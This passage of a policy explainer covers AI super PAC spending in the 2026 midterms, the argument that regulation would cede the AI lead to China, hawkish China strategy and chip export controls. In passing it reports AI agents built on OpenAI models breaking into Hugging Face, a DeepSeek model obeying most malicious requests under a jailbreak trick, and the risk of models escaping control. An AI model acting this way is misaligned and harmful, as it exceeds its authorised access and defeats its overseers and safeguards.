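Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

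NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Stan cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, from a tracker that covered only House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

Of the 48 candidates for Congress that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These rates are weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning can expect about 39 victories even if its money has no effect. Public First's lower rate could mean that its money had little effect, or that it chose closer races, where money is more likely to change the outcome.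 The Democrats' landslide also affected the results, and most of the Republicans whom either group backed in the closest races lost.

Individual races are more informative, but their results are mixed. The most expensive was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, who lost in a heavily Republican state. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act.

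Donors may care more about access to politicians than about winning seats, but access doesn't guarantee that politicians will agree with them. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails".

Leading the Future has the easier job in one respect, because blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever they pass. A preemption law that Democrats dislike faces the same obstacles. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects a comprehensive federal law within a year, so states will probably keep writing the rules for now.

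### Public opinion

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, Lau and colleagues report. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In NDTV Profit's syndicated report, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, predicts that members of Congress will fear these voters more than the industry's money.

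These results should encourage politicians who promise regulation, but neither of NBC's questions was about a law. A voter who expects AI to do harm because it may take her job may have no opinion about audits or incident reports. The question about candidates also combined AI with data centres, so its results included people who mainly objected to having a data centre near their homes.

The results also don't show whether voters want Congress or the states to regulate AI. A pollster could ask "Should the country have one national standard for AI?" or "Should Congress stop your state from regulating AI?" A preemption law could do both, but many people would probably say yes to the first question and no to the second.

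## Would regulation at home hand the lead to China?

Opponents can object that any serious AI rule, federal or state, would help China. The investor Marc Andreessen made a stark version of this race argument in an essay against AI safety regulation. Transformer reports that he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West doesn't.

Trump's version is milder. CBS News published his interview with the columnist Ross Douthat on 8 November 2026 as *60 Minutes Transcript*. Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulations to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

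The argument has four premises:

1. The American lead is small enough for regulation to erase.
2. The proposed rules would slow American developers substantially.
3. China doesn't slow its own developers in the same way.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Whether it succeeds also depends on the rule in question, because some rules slow developers far more than others.

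### How far behind is China?

Trump told CBS that China was about a year behind, according to Arab48. Comparisons of released models suggest a somewhat shorter lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The two estimates partly measure the same gap, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American models are closed.

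In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that American leads disappear quickly. The paper cites Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models. The best American model's lead there over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year.

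These figures probably exaggerate how much China caught up. When two models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between them has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder tasks. The figures are also nearly two years old, and a percentage on Chatbot Arena is hard to convert into months of lead.

Epoch's estimate has gaps too. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any stronger ones that companies keep for internal use. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true lead is longer. The estimate also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. If a country's best model is seven months behind and it has a tenth of the chips, the seven-month figure understates how far behind it is. But that country could still be ahead at using AI in factories, which tests of models don't measure.

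The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which Astral Codex Ten estimates should be worth a lead of one to two years. China's actual lag is shorter, and a likely explanation is that Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones. Abiri lists several ways this happens, including published research, open-weight models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs.

If Chinese companies copy American methods, slowing American developers would also slow China somewhat. A rule that delayed a new American model by three months would also delay the Chinese companies that would have copied its methods, so the American lead would shrink by less than three months. How much less depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure.

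### What higher costs do to the lead

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tests the race argument by calculating how much safety laws would shrink the tenfold compute lead. His rough guess is that they would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. At 2%, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 2% less training, so the lead would fall to 9.8-fold.

Alexander acknowledges that his guess could be ten times too low, and that legislators might pass ten such rules. The table applies his method to these cases and converts the results into time. The conversion uses his estimate that a tenfold lead in compute equals one to two years, and the assumption that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of time.

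| Added training cost | Compute lead that remains | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 100% (ten rules that each add 10%) | 5-fold | 4 to 7 months |

If a tenfold lead is worth only seven months, as Epoch's average might suggest, the losses are even smaller. They also shrink if companies pay for compliance by cutting other spending or raising more money rather than by training smaller models.

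The calculation favours Alexander's side in one respect, because it compares whole countries even though a single company trains each model. If China concentrated its chips in one company while the United States spread its chips across several, the best American developer might have much less than a tenfold lead over its closest Chinese rival. A 2% cost would still reduce that lead by only 2%, which seems unlikely to decide the outcome.

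### Delay matters more than money

Rich companies can raise more money, but they can't recover lost time. A rule that delayed American development by three months would erase most of a four-month lead, which is the low end of both estimates, and almost half of a seven-month lead.

How much damage a delay does depends on whether it holds up a model's release or its training. If a regulator makes a company hold back a finished model for three months, the company can use the model internally and start training the next one. Customers get each model three months late, but the delay needn't grow from one model to the next. The company loses some revenue and some of what it would have learned from users. If the regulator stops training, every later model is late too. With one three-month stop each year, the delays would add up and erase a four-month lead in the second year.

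A disclosure rule need not reduce the US lead over China. None of the three state transparency laws makes a developer wait, so the race argument is weak against all of them. It is much stronger against licensing, especially if officials take months to decide, and strongest against a pause that China doesn't join, which is why Pause AI wants a treaty.

The FRONTIER Act's 90-day suspension orders fall somewhere in between. An order could last for most of a four-month lead, but it would usually stop only one company. If another American company were one month behind, it would take first place after a month, and the country would lose one month of its lead instead of three. The country would lose all three only if the government stopped all the leading developers at once.

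### Can regulation speed up innovation?

Abiri argues that good regulation often makes companies faster. His best examples involve regulators that improved their procedures. The UK's financial regulator cut the average time to get authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. In the United States, the FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress passed reforms in 1992 and later years.

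These examples show that a well-run approval process is faster than a badly run one, but not that either is faster than having no approval process. An AI developer that can release a model today would still be delayed by a regulator that takes 10 months to decide instead of 27.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth. He treats it as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. His claim that investment flows toward regulated markets conflicts with the fall in European venture deals after the GDPR.

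Abiri accepts that bad regulation can do a lot of damage. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His more cautious conclusion, that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do, is easier to defend, but it still allows the argument that badly designed rules could hand China the lead.

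### Does China regulate its own companies?

Trump also told Douthat that "China has no guardrails, by the way", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. David Sacks had made a similar claim in January 2025, when he wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not."

China has had binding rules for public chatbots and other generative AI services since August 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect. According to Abiri, these rules, called the Interim Measures, require companies to file details of their algorithms with the government, carry out security assessments and make sure their products respect "core socialist values". Separate rules for algorithms that recommend content, such as videos, took effect in March 2022.

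The rules have caused at least one long delay. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment.

Approval then became faster. Eleven companies reportedly had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit. The government had also softened the rules before they took effect, dropping a licence requirement that would have covered every service. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri quotes, argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

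The Interim Measures also leave a lot out. They cover only services for the Chinese public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without going through the same process. They are also mainly about content, and an official who checks whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party learns little about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

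China is stricter than the United States about what a public chatbot may say and when a company may launch it. SB 53 goes further than China's rules on catastrophic risks by requiring companies to publish safety plans. Neither country's rules do much to slow the training of more powerful models. The United States has no law that limits training. A critic of regulation can fairly say that China wouldn't match such a law, but that objection doesn't apply to SB 53.

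Current Chinese rules are also a poor guide to what China might do later. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that when Douthat said Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there. Xi could probably stop a Chinese training run much faster than Congress could stop an American one, and he could let it restart just as fast. Americans who relied on China's restraint would want a way to check that it was continuing.

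Abiri thinks a similar race argument influences policy in Beijing, although he notes that outsiders have to infer this from public statements and changes to the rules. If he is right, each government may keep its rules weak because it expects the other to do the same. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Both countries might prefer stricter rules that bind them equally, but neither wants to go first. This gives them a reason to negotiate, though it doesn't prove that either would be wise to accept a long delay alone.

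### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Trump said in August 2026 that whoever wins the AI race wins, and that AI is many times bigger than the internet (Dincel, 2026, *Trump says 'can't let China beat us' at AI, crypto*). Abiri describes this approach as winning first and tidying up later. He thinks it makes sense only if the lead lasts, if regulation slows developers enough to matter, and if being first adds more security than the lack of rules takes away. Since rivals catch up within months, he concludes that the United States would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

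Alexander and Abiri both reject the race argument, but for almost opposite reasons. Alexander thinks the lead over China is too large for safety laws to affect much, while Abiri thinks it is too short-lived to justify giving up those laws. Someone who makes the race argument has to believe both that safety laws could erase the lead and that keeping it is worth going without them.

These beliefs are consistent if a small lead at a critical point can decide the race. If AI systems become able to do most AI research, the country that reaches this point four months early might pull far ahead, because its systems would improve their successors while its rival was still catching up. The months just before that point would then be extremely valuable. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, being four months behind is only a nuisance. Europe's two-month wait for Bard,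 for example, did no obvious lasting harm.

Safety rules can slow American AI development, but Alexander argues that some might lengthen the lead over China, so even someone who believes the race has a finish line has reason to consider them. Good security that stops an AI system from getting out of a data centre also stops Chinese spies from getting in and copying the weights. Chips that report their location would help governments enforce a pause and make it harder to smuggle American chips into China.

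Suppose, with invented figures, that the lead is seven months and that a theft of the best American model would wipe it out. A security rule that cut the chance of theft from 20% to 10% a year would save about three weeks of the lead each year on average. That is several times the loss from a 2% rise in training costs. SB 53 probably achieves much less, because developers set their own standards under it.

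Being first to build the most advanced AI matters less to people who expect the contest to be about applications. Alexander thinks China's plan is to accept weaker models for now and use them more widely, in robots, drones and factories. If that works, an American model that is a year ahead might lose to a Chinese one that already runs thousands of production lines. He therefore thinks rules for ordinary users of AI, like those in Colorado's 2024 act, threaten America's position more than safety laws do.

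This is a good reason to worry about application rules in general, but Colorado's act is an odd example. Slower adoption of hiring or lending software might make American companies a little less efficient, but it would hardly change the balance of power with China. A rule that made it much harder to use AI in factories, power plants or weapons would matter far more.

### The race argument as a lobbying tool

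American technology companies were using the race argument before legislators tried to regulate frontier models. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Transformer reports that he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country "fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing, which Abiri cites, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case senators proposed a breakup.

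A company could also use the argument to ask for money. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The argument that regulation would hand China the lead had some basis when Andreessen Horowitz's campaign used it against SB 1047 in 2024, because that bill could have kept a company from releasing a dangerous model. In 2025 a group with funding from Meta ran Facebook and television ads about the race with China, and the group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

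OpenAI used the argument most broadly in its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan. The submission mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, brings it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the race as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. It also warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal preemption partly on the same grounds. Anthropic, which has been friendlier to safety laws, also wrote about American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

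The critics of this lobbying also have interests. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks. That is a reason to treat Transformer's choice of examples as carefully as the companies' warnings.

OpenAI benefits from weaker state laws whether or not stricter ones would help China, so its motive doesn't settle whether its argument is sound. The lobbying record is a good reason to ask for specifics, such as how many months of delay a particular rule would cause and how a company arrived at that number. A company that opposes a disclosure law should find these questions hard to answer.

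Someone who worries that a safety law will shrink the American lead should worry much more about selling advanced chips to China, which would shrink the compute lead far more than 2%. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety laws, including Sacks, have nevertheless favoured looser chip controls. Sacks could reply that these sales keep China dependent on American technology. But he would then be conceding that another goal can justify a somewhat smaller lead, which is what supporters of safety laws say about preventing a catastrophe.

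## Why do some people want a hawkish policy toward China?

Someone can think that safety laws barely shorten the American lead over China in AI and still want that lead to be as long as possible. Hawks fear what China's army could do if it had better AI than its rivals, and what an authoritarian government could do with a lead that nobody could challenge. Some also argue that a long lead makes AI safer, because the leader has time to slow down and test its models. Most hawks rely on chip controls to preserve the lead, but they disagree about whether the United States should also speed up.

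### Military and economic power

The National Security Commission on AI made the military case to Congress in 2021, warning that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" (quoted in Transformer). The commission wanted more Pentagon spending, more federal money for AI research, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. It aimed to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. A generation lasts roughly two to three years, so that meant a lead of four years or more.

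The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on trade and security, went further in November 2024. Its top recommendation was a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The government would give AI companies long contracts and give the project priority for supplies.

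Controls on chip-making equipment slow China down without requiring anyone in America to hurry, whereas a Manhattan Project for AI would rush American development and might persuade China to start its own. Someone can therefore consistently support the controls and oppose the crash programme.

Both proposals assume that advanced AI will bring a country enormous power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by imagining a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research, making drones and so on. He thinks a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing American marines from the Second World War. The geniuses would also speed up research on chips, medicines and materials, so a lead in AI could bring an economic lead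 too.

Hacking is a less speculative example. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to the company's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The paper argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

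Hawks assume that the Chinese army can use whatever Chinese companies build. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and now leads national security policy at Anthropic, defends this assumption in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He points out that Chinese cloud companies already serve the country's security agencies, and he thinks they are unlikely to exclude AI from those services. He also thinks Chinese technology companies stopped resisting such work after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. Anthropic says that the army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

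This is good evidence that better Chinese AI would strengthen China's army, but not that it would let China dominate everyone else. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States must keep up with China but complains that Amodei never explains how a better model leads to military domination. An army of drones also needs minerals, factories and trained engineers, and China is already strong in manufacturing. A country with hundreds of nuclear warheads is hard to dominate, however good its rival's drones are.

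Amodei also assumes a three-year gap in his comparison with swordsmen, while Epoch AI estimates that China lags by seven months on average. At the present pace of AI progress, a seven-month lead would hardly ever decide a war. Hawks who think it could decide one usually expect progress to become much faster.

### An authoritarian state in the lead

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and make a decade of progress in a year or less. At that speed, a seven-month lead could amount to several years of progress at today's pace, which might be a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer reports that he expected China's leaders to recognize how much AGI mattered and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

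Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if the build-out he called for happens, though he may simply have invested according to his beliefs.

A decisive advantage would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but hawks think an authoritarian government would do the most harm with it. Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on people to watch, arrest and shoot other people. When enough police officers and soldiers refuse, a dictatorship can fall. AI systems that read every message and control armed drones would not refuse unless their makers had designed them to. A dictatorship with such systems might last forever, and many hawks fear this more than losing a war.

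China's record gives supporters of a hawkish policy some reason to worry. Its security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and Anthropic says Chinese exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. But China's leaders could use AI this way at home even if American models were a year ahead. Keeping China from leading in AI might limit its power over other countries but do much less for people in Xinjiang.

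In 2024, Amodei argued for an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND, an American research institute. As Transformer describes it, a group of democracies would build AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or stay as they were and face a much stronger military alliance.

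By June 2026 Amodei was describing a coalition that countries could join in stages. Members would share chips and defend one another, deny chips to their adversaries and agree not to use AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and a country that was not a natural ally could join by meeting the coalition's standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. But China would have to give up much of its surveillance to qualify, so its present government is unlikely to see this as an invitation.

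In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy of having a coalition of democracies race to build AGI "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition's good intentions won't help anyone if it wins the race and then loses control of what it built.

One can also doubt that democracies would use such power well, and Amodei shares this worry. He wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, because a president with an automated drone army wouldn't need soldiers' consent either. The hawkish case is stronger if democracies adopt such limits before they win, since nobody may be able to impose them afterwards.

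### A longer lead as time for caution

Many safety advocates who support a hawkish policy do so because they think it reduces the risk of accidents. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario for 2028, tighter controls have given the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the pessimistic scenario, China is only a few months behind, so companies on both sides rush their releases and governments are afraid to regulate.

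On this view, a country that is ahead in AI can use its lead to work on safety. Bauschard reports Amodei's position that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. With a seven-month lead, American companies could spend up to seven extra months on safety before a Chinese developer caught up. With an 18-month lead, they could spend up to 18. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to get safety right.

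A wide lead could also mean fewer developers to regulate. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Congress can bind the American companies with a single law, but binding DeepSeek would require an agreement with Beijing and a way to verify compliance. If chip controls push DeepSeek far behind, an American law would cover every developer at the frontier.

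Hawks also argue that Chinese developers are less careful. Anthropic cites a finding that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a US government test, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove any safeguards.

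The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to ignore, although the figures come from an American agency and a DeepSeek competitor is citing them. The number of published tests is weaker evidence, because a company may test its models and keep the results private. Neither finding is about misalignment. A model that refuses to help terrorists could still escape its developer's control, as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI's models suggests.

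The biggest problem with the argument about time is that a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing one another. If Google is a month behind OpenAI, OpenAI has a reason to hurry even if China is two years behind. The United States can use its lead for safety only if a law or an agreement makes all the leading companies wait. Someone who opposes every such rule can still defend a long lead on military and political grounds, but can't claim that the time will be used for safety.

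A lead may not make an agreement with China easier, either. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, because it then has more influence. But in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal to slow AI that would leave it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to get a deal that slows both countries. Both could be right if the United States can use its lead to bargain, but it would then have to offer to give up some of that lead.

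### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei has not softened on China, even though he now wants the industry to slow down. In September 2026 he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. That month, in an essay that also called for slower AI progress, he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. He asked the government to do four things:

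- sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the machines that make them
- crack down on chip smuggling
- stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad
- prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of someone else's

Amodei is a hawk who also supports engagement with China, as long as the United States keeps its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the new incident channel and repeated that the United States should seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He added that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

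Beijing responded mostly to the hawkish part of Amodei's September essay. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fearmongering.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in a hawkish policy, since it competes with Chinese developers and says they copy its models. But it has also given up some business for the policy. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve firms anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in restricted countries such as China.

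### How much extra risk is a lead worth?

Staying ahead of China may require American companies to take more risks, for instance by shortening their safety tests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much racing adds to the danger, how much more likely it makes an American win, and how bad a Chinese win would be.

Let *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and *w* the chance that the United States finishes first. Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1 and an American win with AI under control as a loss of 0. A Chinese win with AI under control is a loss of *d*. If *d* is 0.5, for example, a Chinese win is half as bad as the catastrophe. The expected loss is then:

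*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*)*d*

The *m* at the start covers cases where AI escapes control, which are equally bad whoever built it, and the rest covers cases where AI stays under control and China finishes first.

Suppose racing gives *m* = 0.20 and *w* = 0.90, while restraint gives *m* = 0.15 and *w* = 0.70. The expected loss is then 0.20 + 0.08*d* from racing and 0.15 + 0.255*d* from restraint, so racing does better only if *d* is above about 0.29. The table changes one number at a time. All the values here and in the table are invented.

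| Assumption | *m* if racing | *m* if restrained | *w* if racing | *w* if restrained | Racing does better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Racing is much more dangerous | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Racing adds hardly any danger | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Restraint gives up more of the lead | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
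| Restraint gives up little of the lead | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

In the last row, racing is a mistake unless a Chinese win would be worse than the catastrophe. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some reason to think this row is realistic. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American developers, so it concludes that restraint would shrink the American lead but probably not end it. Transformer adds that China's government has made no concerted effort to centralise its compute, which a state-led push for AGI would require. If China isn't trying hard to finish first, restraint is less likely to let it win.

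The formula assumes that AI is equally likely to escape control whoever builds it, but Amodei expects Chinese developers to take more risks, which favours the hawks' case. If the chance of misalignment is 30% whenever China finishes first, and otherwise as in the first example, racing does better when *d* is above about 0.11.

It also assumes that an American win would do no harm. If that win were a loss of 0.1, because it gave a few people in Washington or San Francisco too much power, the threshold in the first example would rise from 0.29 to about 0.36.

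Chip controls may avoid this trade-off. If they make an American win more likely without increasing the risk of misalignment, they reduce the expected loss for anyone who thinks a Chinese win would be at all bad. So someone can oppose a race and still support the controls, provided the controls work and don't provoke a more dangerous race.

### Would a Chinese win be as bad as misalignment?

People who agree about every risk in the first example, including the risk of losing control of AI, can still disagree about whether to race if they disagree about how bad a Chinese win would be. For someone who thinks it would be as bad as the catastrophe, *d* is 1, and the expected loss is 0.28 from racing and 0.405 from restraint, so they should favor racing. For someone who thinks it would be only a tenth as bad, *d* is 0.1, and the expected loss is 0.208 from racing and about 0.176 from restraint,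 so they should favor restraint.

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, argued about this online after the 2024 commission called for its Manhattan Project. Some thought their own community had helped make Washington hawkish. One participant argued that an arms race would be a bad idea even if there were only a 5% chance that AI is hard to align with human goals.

Another participant replied that many hawks consider an AI that follows China's values about as bad as a misaligned one. For them, a 5% chance that alignment is hard isn't a decisive argument against a hawkish policy if China has more than a 5% chance of ending up with an AI it controls. In a separate reply, someone called the hawks' position unreasonable because China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good experiences.

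That is a strong reply to anyone who puts *d* near 1 and takes misalignment to mean that everyone dies. Most people in China today are glad to be alive, and a world full of such lives is far better than an empty one. A hawk who considers a Chinese win as bad as extinction has to believe either that life under it would be barely worth living or that nearly all the future's value depends on political freedom.

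The reply is less effective against a more moderate hawk. The outcome would depend on the values of the few people who controlled the AI, which may differ from those of the Chinese public. A permanent dictatorship could also prevent people from ever correcting its mistakes, including mistakes about which lives matter. Someone who gives great weight to the distant future could therefore put *d* at 0.4 while expecting most people to live comfortably. With the numbers in the first example, that is enough to favour racing.

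Estimates of *d* also depend on who would bear the loss. A person in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, has much more to fear from a Chinese win than a person in Switzerland does. Even someone who cares equally about everyone has to guess how China would use a decisive advantage. They would put *d* much lower if they expected China mainly to protect its own government than if they expected it to rule other countries.

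## Do export controls work, and what do they cost?

Chip controls could lengthen the American lead without making anyone rush AI development, but only if they slow China down. They seem to limit how much compute Chinese companies have. Their downsides are harder to measure, partly because China was already trying to replace American chips before the controls began.

### How the controls work

American export controls usually require a company to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before it sends a listed product to China. BIS judges some applications case by case and reviews others under a "presumption of denial", which means it usually refuses them. The rules also cover many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including Nvidia's chips, most of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

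The October 2022 rules restricted chips that had both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had most of the power of its best chip, the H100, but slower connections. It sold the H800 legally in China for about seven months. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by limiting processing power regardless of connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

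BIS also restricts exports of chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. These controls may matter more in the long run, because a country that can't buy the machines will struggle to make its own chips.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, but many other friendly countries, including Poland and Switzerland, would have faced limits on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

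### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration has changed its mind about chip sales to China several times. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to license them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

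The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect in January. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, if the seller can show that:

- American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips
- China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have received
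- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out banned users.

Trump also wanted the government to take 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why he imposed a 25% tariff on chips entering the country instead, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so they incur the tariff.

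The limit on volume is loose, since China could get one H200 for every two that American customers had received. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 by May 2026. Tencent got permission to buy 150,000, even though the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025.

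Beijing then blocked most of the sales Washington had allowed. The first H200s reached Chinese buyers in August, but only under Chinese import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Financial Express reported in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

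### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies can therefore buy very few new Nvidia chips legally, but until recently they could rent them abroad. As BIS tightened the controls, Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours became leading importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers from local data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

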